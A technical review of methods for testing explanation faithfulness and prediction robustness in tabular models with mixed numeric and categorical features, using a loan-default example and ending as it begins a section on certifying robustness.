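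The paper reports a total of 1,350 experiments, based in part on three kinds of replacement, explanations of both single records and whole data sets, and three repetitions. That total assumes five kinds of reference data, but the paper lists only four, which would give 1,080 experiments.

The three replacements work as follows on mixed data:

- **Median** replaces a number with the column's median and a category with its most common level.
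- **Marginal** draws a value from the feature's training distribution.
- **Maximum distance** moves a number to the furthest value available and draws a category uniformly from its other levels.

All three replacements use only valid levels. Each categorical feature is ranked as a single unit, because ranking its one-hot columns separately would add many entries with scores near zero and leave only a narrow part of the curve informative.

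The study adds three guardrails to each curve. The first is a horizontal line at the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing useful. The second is a vertical line at the rank of the most important of four random-number columns added to the data before training. Features ranked below it are probably unimportant, so the curve beyond that point is not very informative. The third is the curve produced by replacing features in random order, which a good explanation should beat.

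A curve that drops below the horizontal line before reaching the vertical one is a warning sign, because the model is doing worse than one that knows nothing. The paper measures the area of this region, averaged over all data sets, references and explanation methods:

| Replacement | Single-record explanations | Whole-data explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Marginal | 0.008 | 0.004 |
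| Maximum distance | 0.024 | 0.012 |

On the synthetic data, maximum distance produced a very steep fall within the first 15% of features. The loan model shows how the replacement itself can cause such a fall. Suppose debts run from −3 to 3. Maximum distance moves a debt of 0.5 to −3 and a debt of −0.5 to 3. If both applicants own their homes, their default probabilities change from 0.35 and 0.20 to 0.03 and 0.80, so the safer applicant now looks far riskier. The replacement has reversed the information about debt instead of removing it. Almost any feature that the model relies on would produce a steep fall this way, so the fall is weak evidence that the explanation ranked the features correctly. *BASED-XAI* attributes the result to a further problem, which is that moving several features to their extremes at once creates records unlike anything in the training data.

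The horizontal guardrail is less sensitive to bad replacements of categories. On the census data, some curves stayed above it even with maximum-distance replacement, probably because eight of the 14 features are categorical and replacing a category with a random other level is a much milder change than replacing a number with an extreme one. Median replacement never changes an owner's housing, so it can't check the housing scores of the 60% of loan applicants who own their homes. The area measure can't detect this weakness. Marginal replacement has almost the same area but changes housing in 40% of owners' copies, so it is the better choice for categories.

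Retraining the model without the ablated features would avoid strange inputs, but the result would describe a new model instead of the one the analyst wanted to explain.

The choice of reference data mattered most for explanations of single records. The area between their ablation curve and the random-order curve was 0.229 when the reference was a sample from the opposite class, 0.195 for a general training sample, 0.081 for the median and 0.037 for the five nearest neighbours. For whole-data explanations, the area ranged only from 0.087 to 0.112.

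### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It treats the attribution φ as a prediction of how much the output will change, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[(Σ_j φ_j (x_j − x̃_j) − (f(x) − f(x̃)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. For categorical features, the result depends heavily on the distribution of the perturbed input x̃. Suppose the explanation gives the loan applicant one score for owning her home, and the test changes only her housing. One score can't match the different effects of switching to each of the two other housing levels, so the score with the lowest infidelity is the average of those effects, weighted by how often the test draws each level.

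LIME's coefficient is the same kind of average. It is −0.194 when LIME draws levels by training share and −0.264 when it draws them uniformly. If the test uses the training shares, the first coefficient has an infidelity of 0.004 and the second 0.009. If the test draws the two alternatives equally often, the infidelities are 0.014 and 0.009. Each version of LIME therefore has the lower infidelity when the test samples levels the same way it does. Separate scores for each alternative level would have zero infidelity in both tests.

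### Maximum sensitivity and relative stability

Maximum sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation e within a distance ε of the input. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. Agarwal and colleagues use relative input stability, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖e(x̃) − e(x)‖, over x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ < ε

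relative input stability = max (‖e(x̃) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖) / (‖x̃ − x‖ / ‖x‖), over x̃ with the same predicted class

A high relative input stability means that the explanation is unstable, despite the measure's name. A related measure, relative output stability, divides by the change in the predicted probabilities instead.

On mixed data, the distance between inputs is a problem in both formulas. Changing a 0/1 column moves the input by 1, and changing a one-hot category moves it by √2, or about 1.41. Numeric noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves a feature by about 0.05. For maximum sensitivity, any ε up to 1 therefore excludes every category change. For relative input stability, a change of housing category must alter the explanation 28 times as much as a numeric step of 0.05 to produce the same ratio. Since the measure takes the maximum ratio, numeric draws will nearly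 always determine it.

Agarwal and colleagues' stability tests use very small noise, σ = 0.00001, which makes this worse. LIME's housing coefficient for the loan applicant typically differs by about 0.002 between two runs because the neighbours are random. Dividing that difference by a step of 0.00001 gives 200. Making her a renter changes the coefficient from −0.194 to +0.143, but dividing that change of 0.337 by a step of 1.41 gives only 0.24. The measure would therefore pick up LIME's sampling error and miss its response to a change of housing.

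The published scores fit this pattern. For logistic regression, the average logarithm of relative input stability was 1.95 for Integrated Gradients and a little over 3 for two other gradient methods, but roughly 10 to 15 for LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and random scores. The four methods with the higher values are the only ones that use random draws, so the test may have measured little more than whether a method uses them.

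The rule that the predicted class must stay the same is sensible, because an explanation should change when the decision does, but it causes another problem. For the loan applicant, it discards every change of housing, so her score describes only her debt. If debt is normally distributed, the rule discards a switch to renting for 25% of all owners and a switch to other housing for 63%. The lender approves these owners but would refuse them after the switch, so the test leaves out the category changes that matter most to them.

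It is better to test the two kinds of change separately and report how many copies the class rule removes for each feature. For category changes, the analyst can check whether the explanation changes as much as the model's behaviour justifies. For example, on the scale of the loan score s, changing the applicant to a renter should raise housing's contribution from −0.32 to +0.38 and leave debt's at +0.4.

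The software that computes stability measures also needs checking. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested maximum and average sensitivity on images. Both measures gave a perfect 0 for a decision tree's own explanations. For explanations made of random Gaussian noise, the researchers expected 1 but got 0.011 and 0.010, which would mean almost perfect stability. They attribute this to how the measures define a neighbourhood. But two independent draws from a standard normal distribution differ by about 1.1 on average, so random explanations with even one feature should score above 1 under the formula. The fault may therefore lie in the implementation or in some rescaling. Running the code on random explanations is a simple test, and this implementation failed it.

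### Neighbours close to the data

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, perturb each record towards real ones. They group the validation data into clusters of about ten records and represent each cluster by its most central record, the medoid. To perturb a record, they find its cluster and pick at random one of the nearest other medoids (five by default). Each numeric feature then moves a small random fraction of the way towards that medoid's value, 5% on average by default. Each categorical feature takes that medoid's level with a default probability of 5% and otherwise stays the same.

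The new level is always valid and comes from a similar record. The whole perturbed record may still be implausible, because a category can change completely while the numbers move only 5% of the way. Vascotto and colleagues illustrate the method on a spiral-shaped data set, where the perturbed records stay close to the spiral, but that data set has no categorical features.

They generate 100 perturbed copies of a record, discard those with a different predicted class, and tune the settings so that at least 95% keep the predicted class on average. This tuning favours low rates of category change when the categories strongly affect the prediction. The stability score is the average rank correlation between the record's explanation and those of its copies. Their explainers give every inactive one-hot column a score of zero. To prevent these zeros from distorting the correlation, they keep only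 the active level's score. The main results use an ensemble that combines the rankings from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Layerwise Relevance Propagation, three methods for neural networks.

There is no true stability to compare the scores with, so they trained three networks of similar accuracy on each data set and checked whether records with stable explanations were also those on which the networks agreed. The AUC in the table is the probability that a record on which the networks agree has a higher stability score than one on which they disagree, where 0.5 is chance level. The "random" column uses Gaussian noise and random changes of level instead of medoids. "Not robust" is the share of test records that score below 0.80 under the medoid method.

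| Data set | Numeric, categorical features | Not robust | AUC, medoid | AUC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 7, 0 | 18.2% | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Cancer | 15, 0 | 26.0% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Mushroom | 0, 21 | 98.8% | none | none |
| White wine | 9, 0 | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Census income | 5, 7 | 29.5% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 5, 9 | 27.7% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Home-equity credit | 14, 2 | 28.0% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
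| Ocean | 8, 0 | 15.3% | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Medoids did better on most of the data sets, but the evidence is weak for mixed data. Of the two data sets with the most even mix of features, medoids did clearly worse on census income and better by less than 0.01 on bank marketing. The cancer result is also fragile, since the networks disagreed on only four of its 50 test records. Vascotto and colleagues treat the higher stability scores from medoids as further support, because they require copies close to the data to score higher than random ones. But a method can also get higher scores just by changing the records less.

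The mushroom data have only categorical features. All three networks classified every training record correctly and agreed on every test record, so there is no AUC. Even so, nearly all the explanations fell below the threshold. Changing a feature from one level to another is a much larger step than moving a number 5% of the way to a neighbour, so the low scores may reflect the size of the perturbation more than the quality of the explanations. Vascotto and colleagues say a threshold chosen for this data set would be lower than 0.80. A single threshold therefore can't be used to compare tables with different kinds of features.

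### Gaussian reliability scores

Some newer work does not address categories. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after a small change. The index has versions for input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and the passage of time.

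The input-noise version uses isotropic Gaussian noise (independent, with the same variance in every column), which is unsuitable for one-hot columns. The problem does not arise in the main experiments, which use brain recordings, motion-sensor data, electricity demand and images, none of which needs categorical inputs.

The index also depends on the scale of the attributions. If Δ is 1, the index is 0.5, but multiplying every attribution by ten lowers it to 0.09. A constant explanation gets a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and show that an explanation with a perfect score can be useless for selecting features. On the version of the index for changes over time, a constant explanation scored 1.00 and a gradient-based one 0.21. A simple predictive model explained none of the variation in the outcome when it used features selected with the constant explanation, and 87% when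 it used features selected with the gradient-based one. They conclude that analysts should combine the index with a test of usefulness.

### Stability guarantees from masks

Another way to test stability is to hide and reveal whole features instead of changing their values. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) take the top-ranked features as the explanation and hide the others. They then reveal a set chosen uniformly at random from all sets of up to r hidden features. The stability rate τ_r is the probability that the prediction stays the same. Revealing a categorical feature counts as one step, just like revealing a numeric one, so the analyst doesn't need to define a distance between categories.

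The stability rate is a simple proportion, so the analyst can estimate it by sampling. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε and δ both 0.05, that is 738, however many features there are. If the analyst only wants to show that at most 5% of the allowed sets change the prediction, 59 samples are enough at 95% confidence, provided that none of them changes it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying "hard" stability, but it still allows a few sets to change the prediction. In a small table, the analyst can check every set instead. With ten hidden features and r = 2 there are only 56 sets, and checking them all gives the exact rate.

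Jin and colleagues tested the method on images and short texts but not on tabular data. On images, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, but the methods were hard to tell apart on text.

They hide features by setting them to zero, but zero can be an ordinary value in a table, and in the loan model's housing columns it would again mean owning. The analyst therefore needs a rule for filling in hidden features, which again means choosing a perturbation model. Suppose the explanation for the loan applicant consists of her debt alone, and the software averages the model's predictions over the housing types. If the software weights the types by their overall shares, her default probability is 0.432 and the lender approves her. Revealing that she owns her home doesn't change the decision, so τ_1 is 1. If the software weights the types equally, the probability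 is 0.530 and the lender refuses her. Revealing that she owns her home then reverses the decision, so τ_1 is 0.5.

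## Testing a trained model with random and worst-case perturbations

Perturbed copies can test a model's predictions as well as its explanations. A random test draws the copies from a distribution and measures how often, or how far, the predictions change. A worst-case test searches for any allowed change that alters a prediction, even one that random sampling would be unlikely to produce.

### Running a random test

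A random test has five steps:

1. Choose a perturbation model, with a budget for each kind of feature.
2. Draw K perturbed copies of every test record.
3. Run the model on the copies and summarise the changes for each record.
4. Average the summaries over records and compare models on the same copies.
5. Look for what the records with the largest changes have in common.

The perturbation budgets should be small, because a good model's output should change when its inputs change a lot. A model whose output never changed would pass any test of this kind.

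One summary is average-case robustness, the probability that the predicted class stays the same:

R(x) = P(class of x̃ = class of x)

For the loan applicant, noise of 0.5 standard deviations in debt reverses the approval in 6.7% of copies, so R is 93.3%. If the analyst also replaces her housing with probability 0.1, choosing between renting and other housing in proportion to their shares, the lender refuses 12.5% of copies and R falls to 87.5%. In a similar test in the earlier grid of noise levels, the lender refused 9.0% of copies, because the redraw often returned "own" and her housing changed in only 4% of copies.

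With K = 100 copies, the 12.5% estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. That is precise enough for an average over thousands of records, but a statement about one applicant requires several thousand copies.

Average-case robustness counts only changes of class, so it depends heavily on how close a record is to the threshold. A renter with a debt of 0.38 is almost at the lender's threshold. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations reverses the decision in 48% of the noisy copies of his record, although his default probability typically changes by only 0.02.

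The root-mean-square score that Prakash and colleagues use measures how far the prediction moves instead. They call each record's value rPPV and the average over all n records ArPPV (average root perturbed prediction volatility):

rPPV_i = √[ (1/K) Σ_k (f(x̃_ik) − f(x_i))² ]

ArPPV = (1/n) Σ_i rPPV_i

The loan applicant's rPPV rises by about a quarter, from 0.089 with noise in debt alone to 0.110 when housing also changes, while her refusal rate nearly doubles. ArPPV has no natural pass mark, so it is mainly useful for comparing models.

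Using the maximum over copies instead of the average gives a more pessimistic score, but this score depends on the number of copies, K. If only the applicant's housing changes, her default probability can change by at most 0.357, when she moves to other housing. At the rate above, ten copies include this move in 12% of runs, and a hundred copies include it in 72%. The maximum over random draws is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and it is comparable only between tests with the same K.

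Neither score uses the true outcomes, so the analyst has to compute a performance measure, such as the AUC, on the perturbed records to find out whether the changes make the model less accurate. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It can stay the same even when ArPPV rises, for example if noise raises every prediction by the same amount.

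### Three models of credit-card default

Prakash and colleagues used this procedure to choose between three models of the Taiwanese credit-card data. The boosted trees were the most accurate but also had the largest gap between training and test performance, which can be a sign of overfitting.

| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.008 |
| Boosted trees | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.035 |
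| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.027 |

The experiment used 100 perturbed copies of each test record, with a budget of 0.05 for numeric features and 0.2 for categorical ones. With raw noise, the linear model was the most stable by most summaries, followed by the trees and then the network. With adaptive noise, the linear model and the trees were about equally stable, and the network was again the most volatile.

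Under numeric noise alone, the network was about as volatile as the trees, so it came last because of the categorical features. When both budgets rose together, the network was the most volatile throughout, and the trees eventually became more stable than the linear model.

Prakash and colleagues cite the features' higher permutation importance in the network as evidence that it relied on them more. This nearly restates the result, since permutation importance also comes from changing a feature and rerunning the model, and it doesn't show whether the reliance is a fault. Better evidence is that the trees reached a higher test AUC while relying less on those features, so the network's extra sensitivity doesn't seem to have made it more accurate than the trees.

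The trees also did best on the accuracy-based summary. They lost more AUC under perturbation than the linear model, but still had the highest AUC of the three models on the perturbed data, so Prakash and colleagues preferred them. That is a reasonable choice for a lender that expects small errors, although the linear model would be safer if stability mattered more than three points of AUC.

### Locating weak regions

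An average can hide a small group of customers with very unstable predictions. To find them, Prakash and colleagues separate the 10% of records with the highest rPPV from the rest and compare the two groups feature by feature. Their measure is the population stability index (PSI). If a level has share a among the volatile records and share b among the others, then

PSI = Σ (a − b) ln(a/b)

where the sum runs over levels, or over bins for a numeric feature. A large value means that the feature's distribution differs between the groups.

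Rare levels can make this index useless. For the boosted trees under raw noise, the repayment status from the earliest month had an infinite PSI because one of its levels occurred in none of the volatile records and about 0.02% of the others. Without that level, the PSI is 0.85, well below the 1.51 for the latest bill amount. It is better to merge such levels before ranking features.

A second method is to fit a decision tree that predicts rPPV from the features. The tree's splits describe the volatile regions directly and can combine several features. Both methods can select a feature that is only correlated with the real cause, so the next step is to perturb the suspected features one at a time.

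High volatility can be correct. If default risk jumps at some level of debt, a good model will be volatile near that level. Prakash and colleagues compare each feature's rPPV with its partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average prediction at each value of the feature. A single steep rise that makes sense to an expert suggests that the model is properly sensitive to the feature, while repeated rises and falls over a short range suggest that it has fitted noise.

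They also count how often the prediction reverses direction within a record's neighbourhood. They describe this count in terms of the second derivative, but a reversal is a change in the sign of the slope, so the analyst should count sign changes. The trees' jagged response to the latest bill amount included several reversals. The response to one of the past payment amounts had both a sharp step and reversals, so its volatility was only partly justified. Constraining the prediction to only rise or only fall as such features increase could remove the unjustified part.

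A categorical feature has no slope, so the analyst has to check each pair of levels. A large change in predictions between high-school education and "others" is reasonable because the actual default rates are far apart. A similar change between "married" and "others" would be suspicious, because the two groups default about equally often. That change could still be right if the difference between the groups depends on another feature, which the analyst can test on held-out records.

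### Faster estimates for Gaussian noise

Random sampling is slow when the model is large or the analyst wants a precise figure for every record. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived formulas that need far fewer model runs. They rely on the fact that a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. For a linear classifier with two classes,

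R(x) = Φ( m / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is how far the score is from the threshold, w is the vector of weights and σ is the noise level. The applicant's score is 0.6 below the threshold and the weight on debt is 0.8, so at σ = 0.5 her robustness is Φ(0.6/0.4) = Φ(1.5) = 93.3%. This is exact, because the lender's decision depends only on whether the linear score s is above zero.

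With more than two classes, noise can push a record across several boundaries at once, so adding up the separate probabilities would count some noisy copies more than once. A multivariate normal distribution with one dimension per rival class avoids this double counting. For nonlinear models, one estimator replaces each boundary with a linear approximation at x. Another builds the approximation from the model's outputs and gradients averaged over a few noisy copies, which makes it more accurate for larger noise.

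On an image classifier, Han and colleagues found that plain sampling needed about 10,000 copies per image and the averaging estimator about five. For 50 images on an ordinary processor, sampling took 1 hour 41 minutes, the averaging estimator 41 seconds and the simple linear approximation 8 seconds. These run times imply much larger speed-ups than the 17 and 35 times given in the paper's text. The formulas were most accurate for small noise and for models with little curvature.

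They tested only images, but the two-class formula extends to mixed data if the analyst applies it to each level of housing and weights the results:

0.9 × 0.933 + 0.0875 × 0.401 + 0.0125 × 0.012 = 0.875

The three terms are for owning, renting and other housing, and their total matches the 87.5% above. With many categorical features there are too many combinations to list, but the analyst can draw the categories at random and use the formula for the numeric noise, which is more precise than drawing everything at random.

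The formulas don't work for trees, because the linear approximation would give perfect robustness even for a record right beside a jump in the tree's output. Han and colleagues also show that their formula holds approximately for other kinds of independent noise when the number of inputs is very large. A few categorical features that occasionally switch to another level don't meet that condition.

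A model's confidence can't replace these estimates. The applicant's predicted probability of repaying is 0.646 at every noise level, but the prediction's robustness to noise in her debt falls from 99.9% at σ = 0.25 to 77% at σ = 1. Han and colleagues also found confidence to be a poor guide to robustness in their tests on images.

### Choosing between clinical models

Small medical data sets often produce several models with nearly equal validation scores. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, choose between them by scoring each model on many perturbed versions of the validation set. They add Gaussian noise to numeric features. An unordered category changes with probability ξ to another level chosen uniformly at random. An ordered category changes with the same probability, but nearby levels are more likely than distant ones. They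 then compare a low percentile of each model's scores, such as the 25th, and select the model with the highest value.

The outcomes stay unchanged, because flipping some would mostly penalise the better model, which predicted more of them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with choosing the model that has the best score on the unperturbed validation set. One of their measures is how many true cases doctors would find by following the model, relative to choosing patients at random, when they can treat only a fixed share of patients. When doctors can treat 10% of patients, choosing by perturbed scores gave the model that did better on external data in 60.0% of repetitions for cervical cancer, choosing by the ordinary score did so in 26.7%, and the rest were ties. For breast cancer, the figures were 52.0% and 20.0%. When doctors can treat 50% or more of patients, the two methods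 gave the better model equally often on the breast cancer data.

This is weak evidence for the framework. The percentages are consistent with about 30 repetitions on the first data set and 25 on the second, which would make the leads roughly 18 to 8 and 13 to 5. Zhang and colleagues also report results at the noise level with the largest advantage, which ranged from one millionth to 0.3 depending on the data set and measure. Noise of one millionth hardly changes a numeric feature, so any advantage there probably comes from the category changes, the handling of ties or chance. They acknowledge that the noise level is crucial and may need expert input.

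The 25th percentile may also differ little from the mean. Each perturbed set contains several copies of every record, and with enough copies the random differences between sets average out. Levene and Harris's θ-robustness has the same problem.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

If a fraction q of draws would change the prediction, K independent draws all miss such a case with probability (1 − q)^K. With noise of 0.25 standard deviations in debt, the model refuses the loan applicant in about 0.14% of copies, so a test with K = 100 produces no refusal in 87% of runs. Someone who can choose the debt figure can cause a refusal with any value above 1.25.

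Categorical features can make failures even harder to find with random perturbations. Suppose a table has 20 categorical features with five levels each, and only one particular pair of changes reverses a decision. There are 3,040 ways to change two features, so 100 random draws of two changes have a 97% chance of missing that pair. Trying all 80 single changes and all 3,040 double changes takes 3,120 model runs and is certain to find it. When only categorical features can change, and only a few at once, a complete search is often feasible and shows whether any allowed change reverses the decision. With numeric features or more changes at once, the analyst has to use either a search method that may miss failures or a certificate, which proves that no allowed change reverses the decision.

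A model can still be unsafe even if an attack on it fails. When an attack does find a failure, the analyst still has to decide whether anyone could produce the input that caused it.

### How category rules change an attack

The set of allowed inputs has to include everything an attacker could submit and nothing else. For a loan form, this means deciding which fields the applicant controls, which levels the form accepts and which combinations it rejects. Limiting the attack to combinations in the training data is too strict if the form would accept others. Checking each field separately may be too loose if the lender compares fields with one another.

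The network traffic tests by Silva and colleagues show how much these rules matter. They used AURORA, their open-source tool, to test CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that classified 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered records correctly. The model's two categorical features were the protocol and the connection state. The table compares HopSkipJump and A2PM with two other attacks, with and without the repair to valid categories and the discount for distance.

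| Attack | Category rules | Accuracy under attack | Predictions changed | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | built in | 11.3% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump | repaired | 57.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump | none | 18.8% | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack | repaired | 90.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Boundary Attack | none | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | either | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |

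The repaired attacks are weak partly because they search among invalid inputs and repair them only at the end. A2PM keeps its inputs valid from the start, and it was the most successful attack and the fastest, taking 0.17 seconds compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump. The repaired attacks' results are therefore weak evidence of what a competent attacker could achieve. Silva and colleagues plan to enforce validity at every step in future versions.

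With valid inputs, the model's robustness score was 65 out of 100 when the tool averaged over all attacks, but 13 when it used only the most effective ones. The average includes Zeroth Order Optimization, which found nothing, probably because it estimates slopes from small steps and a tree model's output is flat between jumps. Adding an attack that doesn't work raises the average without making the model safer, so the worst-case score is the one to use for security.

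Without the category rules, even the worst-case score was 73. The tool discounts two of the score's three components for implausible inputs, but not the third, the relative loss of accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of the 27 points the model lost. Such a score is hard to interpret, and excluding invalid inputs is better than discounting them.

The valid attacks may still allow the attacker too much freedom. AURORA treats a distance of about 4 as plausible here, and changing both categorical fields at once produces that distance. The repair also handles each field separately, so it could pair a protocol with a connection state that the protocol doesn't have. Silva and colleagues name dependencies between features as a possible addition.

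### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are trained in advance on many synthetic tables. The user gives the model a table of labelled records, called the context, and it predicts the labels of new records without further training.

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN stayed accurate on synthetic data when the researchers added irrelevant or correlated columns and mislabelled some of the records. These random changes affect the table as a whole, so the results don't show what happens when the values in a single new record are wrong.

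Worst-case changes to new records did much more damage. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on three data sets, with an attack that aims to keep altered records within rules about valid values and relationships between features. The credit data, for example, had 28 features and nine such rules. The attack first follows the model's gradient, penalizing broken rules and repairing the record after each step. If that fails, it runs a genetic search for inputs that change the prediction, stay close to the original and obey the rules. The table gives the percentage of records in the class of interest that five of the models classified correctly, before and after the attack.

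| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as boosted trees and much more vulnerable than STG, a network that learns to use only some of the features. The true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than the table shows. The table's figures come from 100 rounds of genetic search, and on the phishing data, the foundation models' accuracy under attack more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. Tree models have no usable gradient, so they were tested only with the genetic search, which may have made them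 look less vulnerable than they are.

An attacker may not need access to the model. On the credit data, inputs designed to fool another neural network cut TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did. As a defence, Djilani and colleagues replaced records in the context with attacked copies that kept their correct labels. This raised accuracy under attack on the credit data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still below the 52.6% that STG reached with no defence.

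Perturbations can also target the context given to a tabular foundation model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) replaced the values in each column with their ranks, which keeps the order but removes the distances. Over 24 data sets, this lowered accuracy by 8.0 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2, but only 0.4 for Mitra, which already converts its inputs to quantiles. Flipping the labels of the most central context records reduced the accuracy of all three models by between 2.8 and 3.7 points. The attacks ranked in the same order of severity on 16 data sets with mixed features.

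Biloš and colleagues also found that reordering the columns could change accuracy by up to 8 points. Tests of such a model should therefore keep the context and column order fixed, or their effects will be mixed with those of the perturbation. The published attack results cover whole records, so measuring how much these models depend on the categorical features requires a separate run that changes only those features.

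### Perturbing the learned distribution

Another approach perturbs the model instead of the record. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, measure how much a model's learned probabilities can change before its prediction changes. Because the record's categorical values stay fixed, the analyst doesn't need to define a distance between levels.

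Naive Bayes is the simpler of the two models. For each class, it multiplies the class's share of the training data by the probability of each feature value within that class, then predicts the class with the larger product. Suppose a lender uses only housing status, and 60% of past borrowers repaid. Owners made up 70% of those who repaid and 45% of those who defaulted. For an owner, the products are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for repaying and 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for default, so the model predicts repayment.

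Now let every probability be wrong by up to δ, in whichever direction hurts the prediction most. The prediction holds as long as

(0.6 − δ)(0.7 − δ) > (0.4 + δ)(0.45 + δ)

and the two sides are equal at δ = 0.112. This is the owner's robustness under total variation distance, which limits how much probability can move from some outcomes to others. Another option, chi-squared divergence, allows smaller absolute errors for rare levels. The table gives the robustness for each kind of housing under both.

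| Housing | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Prediction | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 70% | 45% | repay | 0.112 | 0.053 |
| Rent | 27% | 47% | default | 0.015 | 0.0010 |
| Other | 3% | 8% | default | 0.013 | 0.0029 |

The owner's prediction is by far the most robust under either measure, but the two measures rank renting and other housing in opposite orders. The method thus requires choosing how wrong the learned probabilities might be, instead of choosing a distance between levels. It is also limited to models that learn a full probability distribution, and Detavernier and De Bock describe it for discrete features, so numeric ones need binning first. A prediction with a high score could still change if the housing code were wrong, so a lender worried about data errors still has to perturb the inputs.

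Their second model, the generative forest, is a random forest that also learns the distribution of the features. They perturbed the weights that each tree gives to its branches. On 11 data sets, they rejected the least robust predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes with chi-squared divergence, accuracy rose from 82.2% after rejecting 10% of predictions to 93.1% after rejecting 90%.

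For the forests, total variation gave accuracies of 84.0% and 90.5%. Three other uncertainty measures that need no retraining did worse, and their accuracy fell from about 83.8% to 81.4% as rejections increased. Measures based on retraining the model many times were competitive, and one reached 91.7% at the 90% rejection rate. Detavernier and De Bock don't name a best measure, because the ranking varied with the model and the rejection rate.

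## Certifying robustness to combined numeric and categorical changes

Certifying a prediction directly means proving that no change within the budget can alter it, which takes too much computation for most large models. Randomized smoothing replaces the model with an average of its outputs over noisy copies of the input, and a guarantee for this average is much easier to calculate.

To classify a record, the analyst draws many noisy copies, runs the original model on each, and finds the share p assigned to a given class. The smoothed model predicts that class if p is above a threshold τ, usually one half. (When the class is the original model's own prediction, p is the average-case robustness from the random tests.) Two similar records have similar noisy copies, so a small change to the record can't change p much. The certificate is a lower limit on p after the change.

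### The worst model with the same average

The analyst knows p but assumes nothing about how the original model works, so the lower limit has to hold for every model with that p. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies the least robust of these models. As *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains, this model gives the original class to copies that are likely around the original record but unlikely around the changed one. To construct it, the analyst ranks all possible copies by the ratio of the first probability to the second and assigns the original class from the top of the ranking until the total probability around the original record is p. The lower limit is the share of copies around the changed record that get this class.

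*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies the lemma to Gaussian noise. The ratio then depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the change, so the worst model has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. If the record moves a distance r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the share falls to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stays above τ for every move shorter than

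radius = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. For the loan applicant, with noise of 0.5 in her debt alone, p is 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. Her debt would have to rise by exactly 0.75 for the lender to refuse her. The radius matches this distance because the lender's rule for debt is itself a flat boundary.

The analyst estimates p by sampling, so has to use a lower confidence limit. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the original class, the 99% lower limit is about 0.893 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.62. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.3σ, even if all 10,000 copies get the original class.

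### One categorical field

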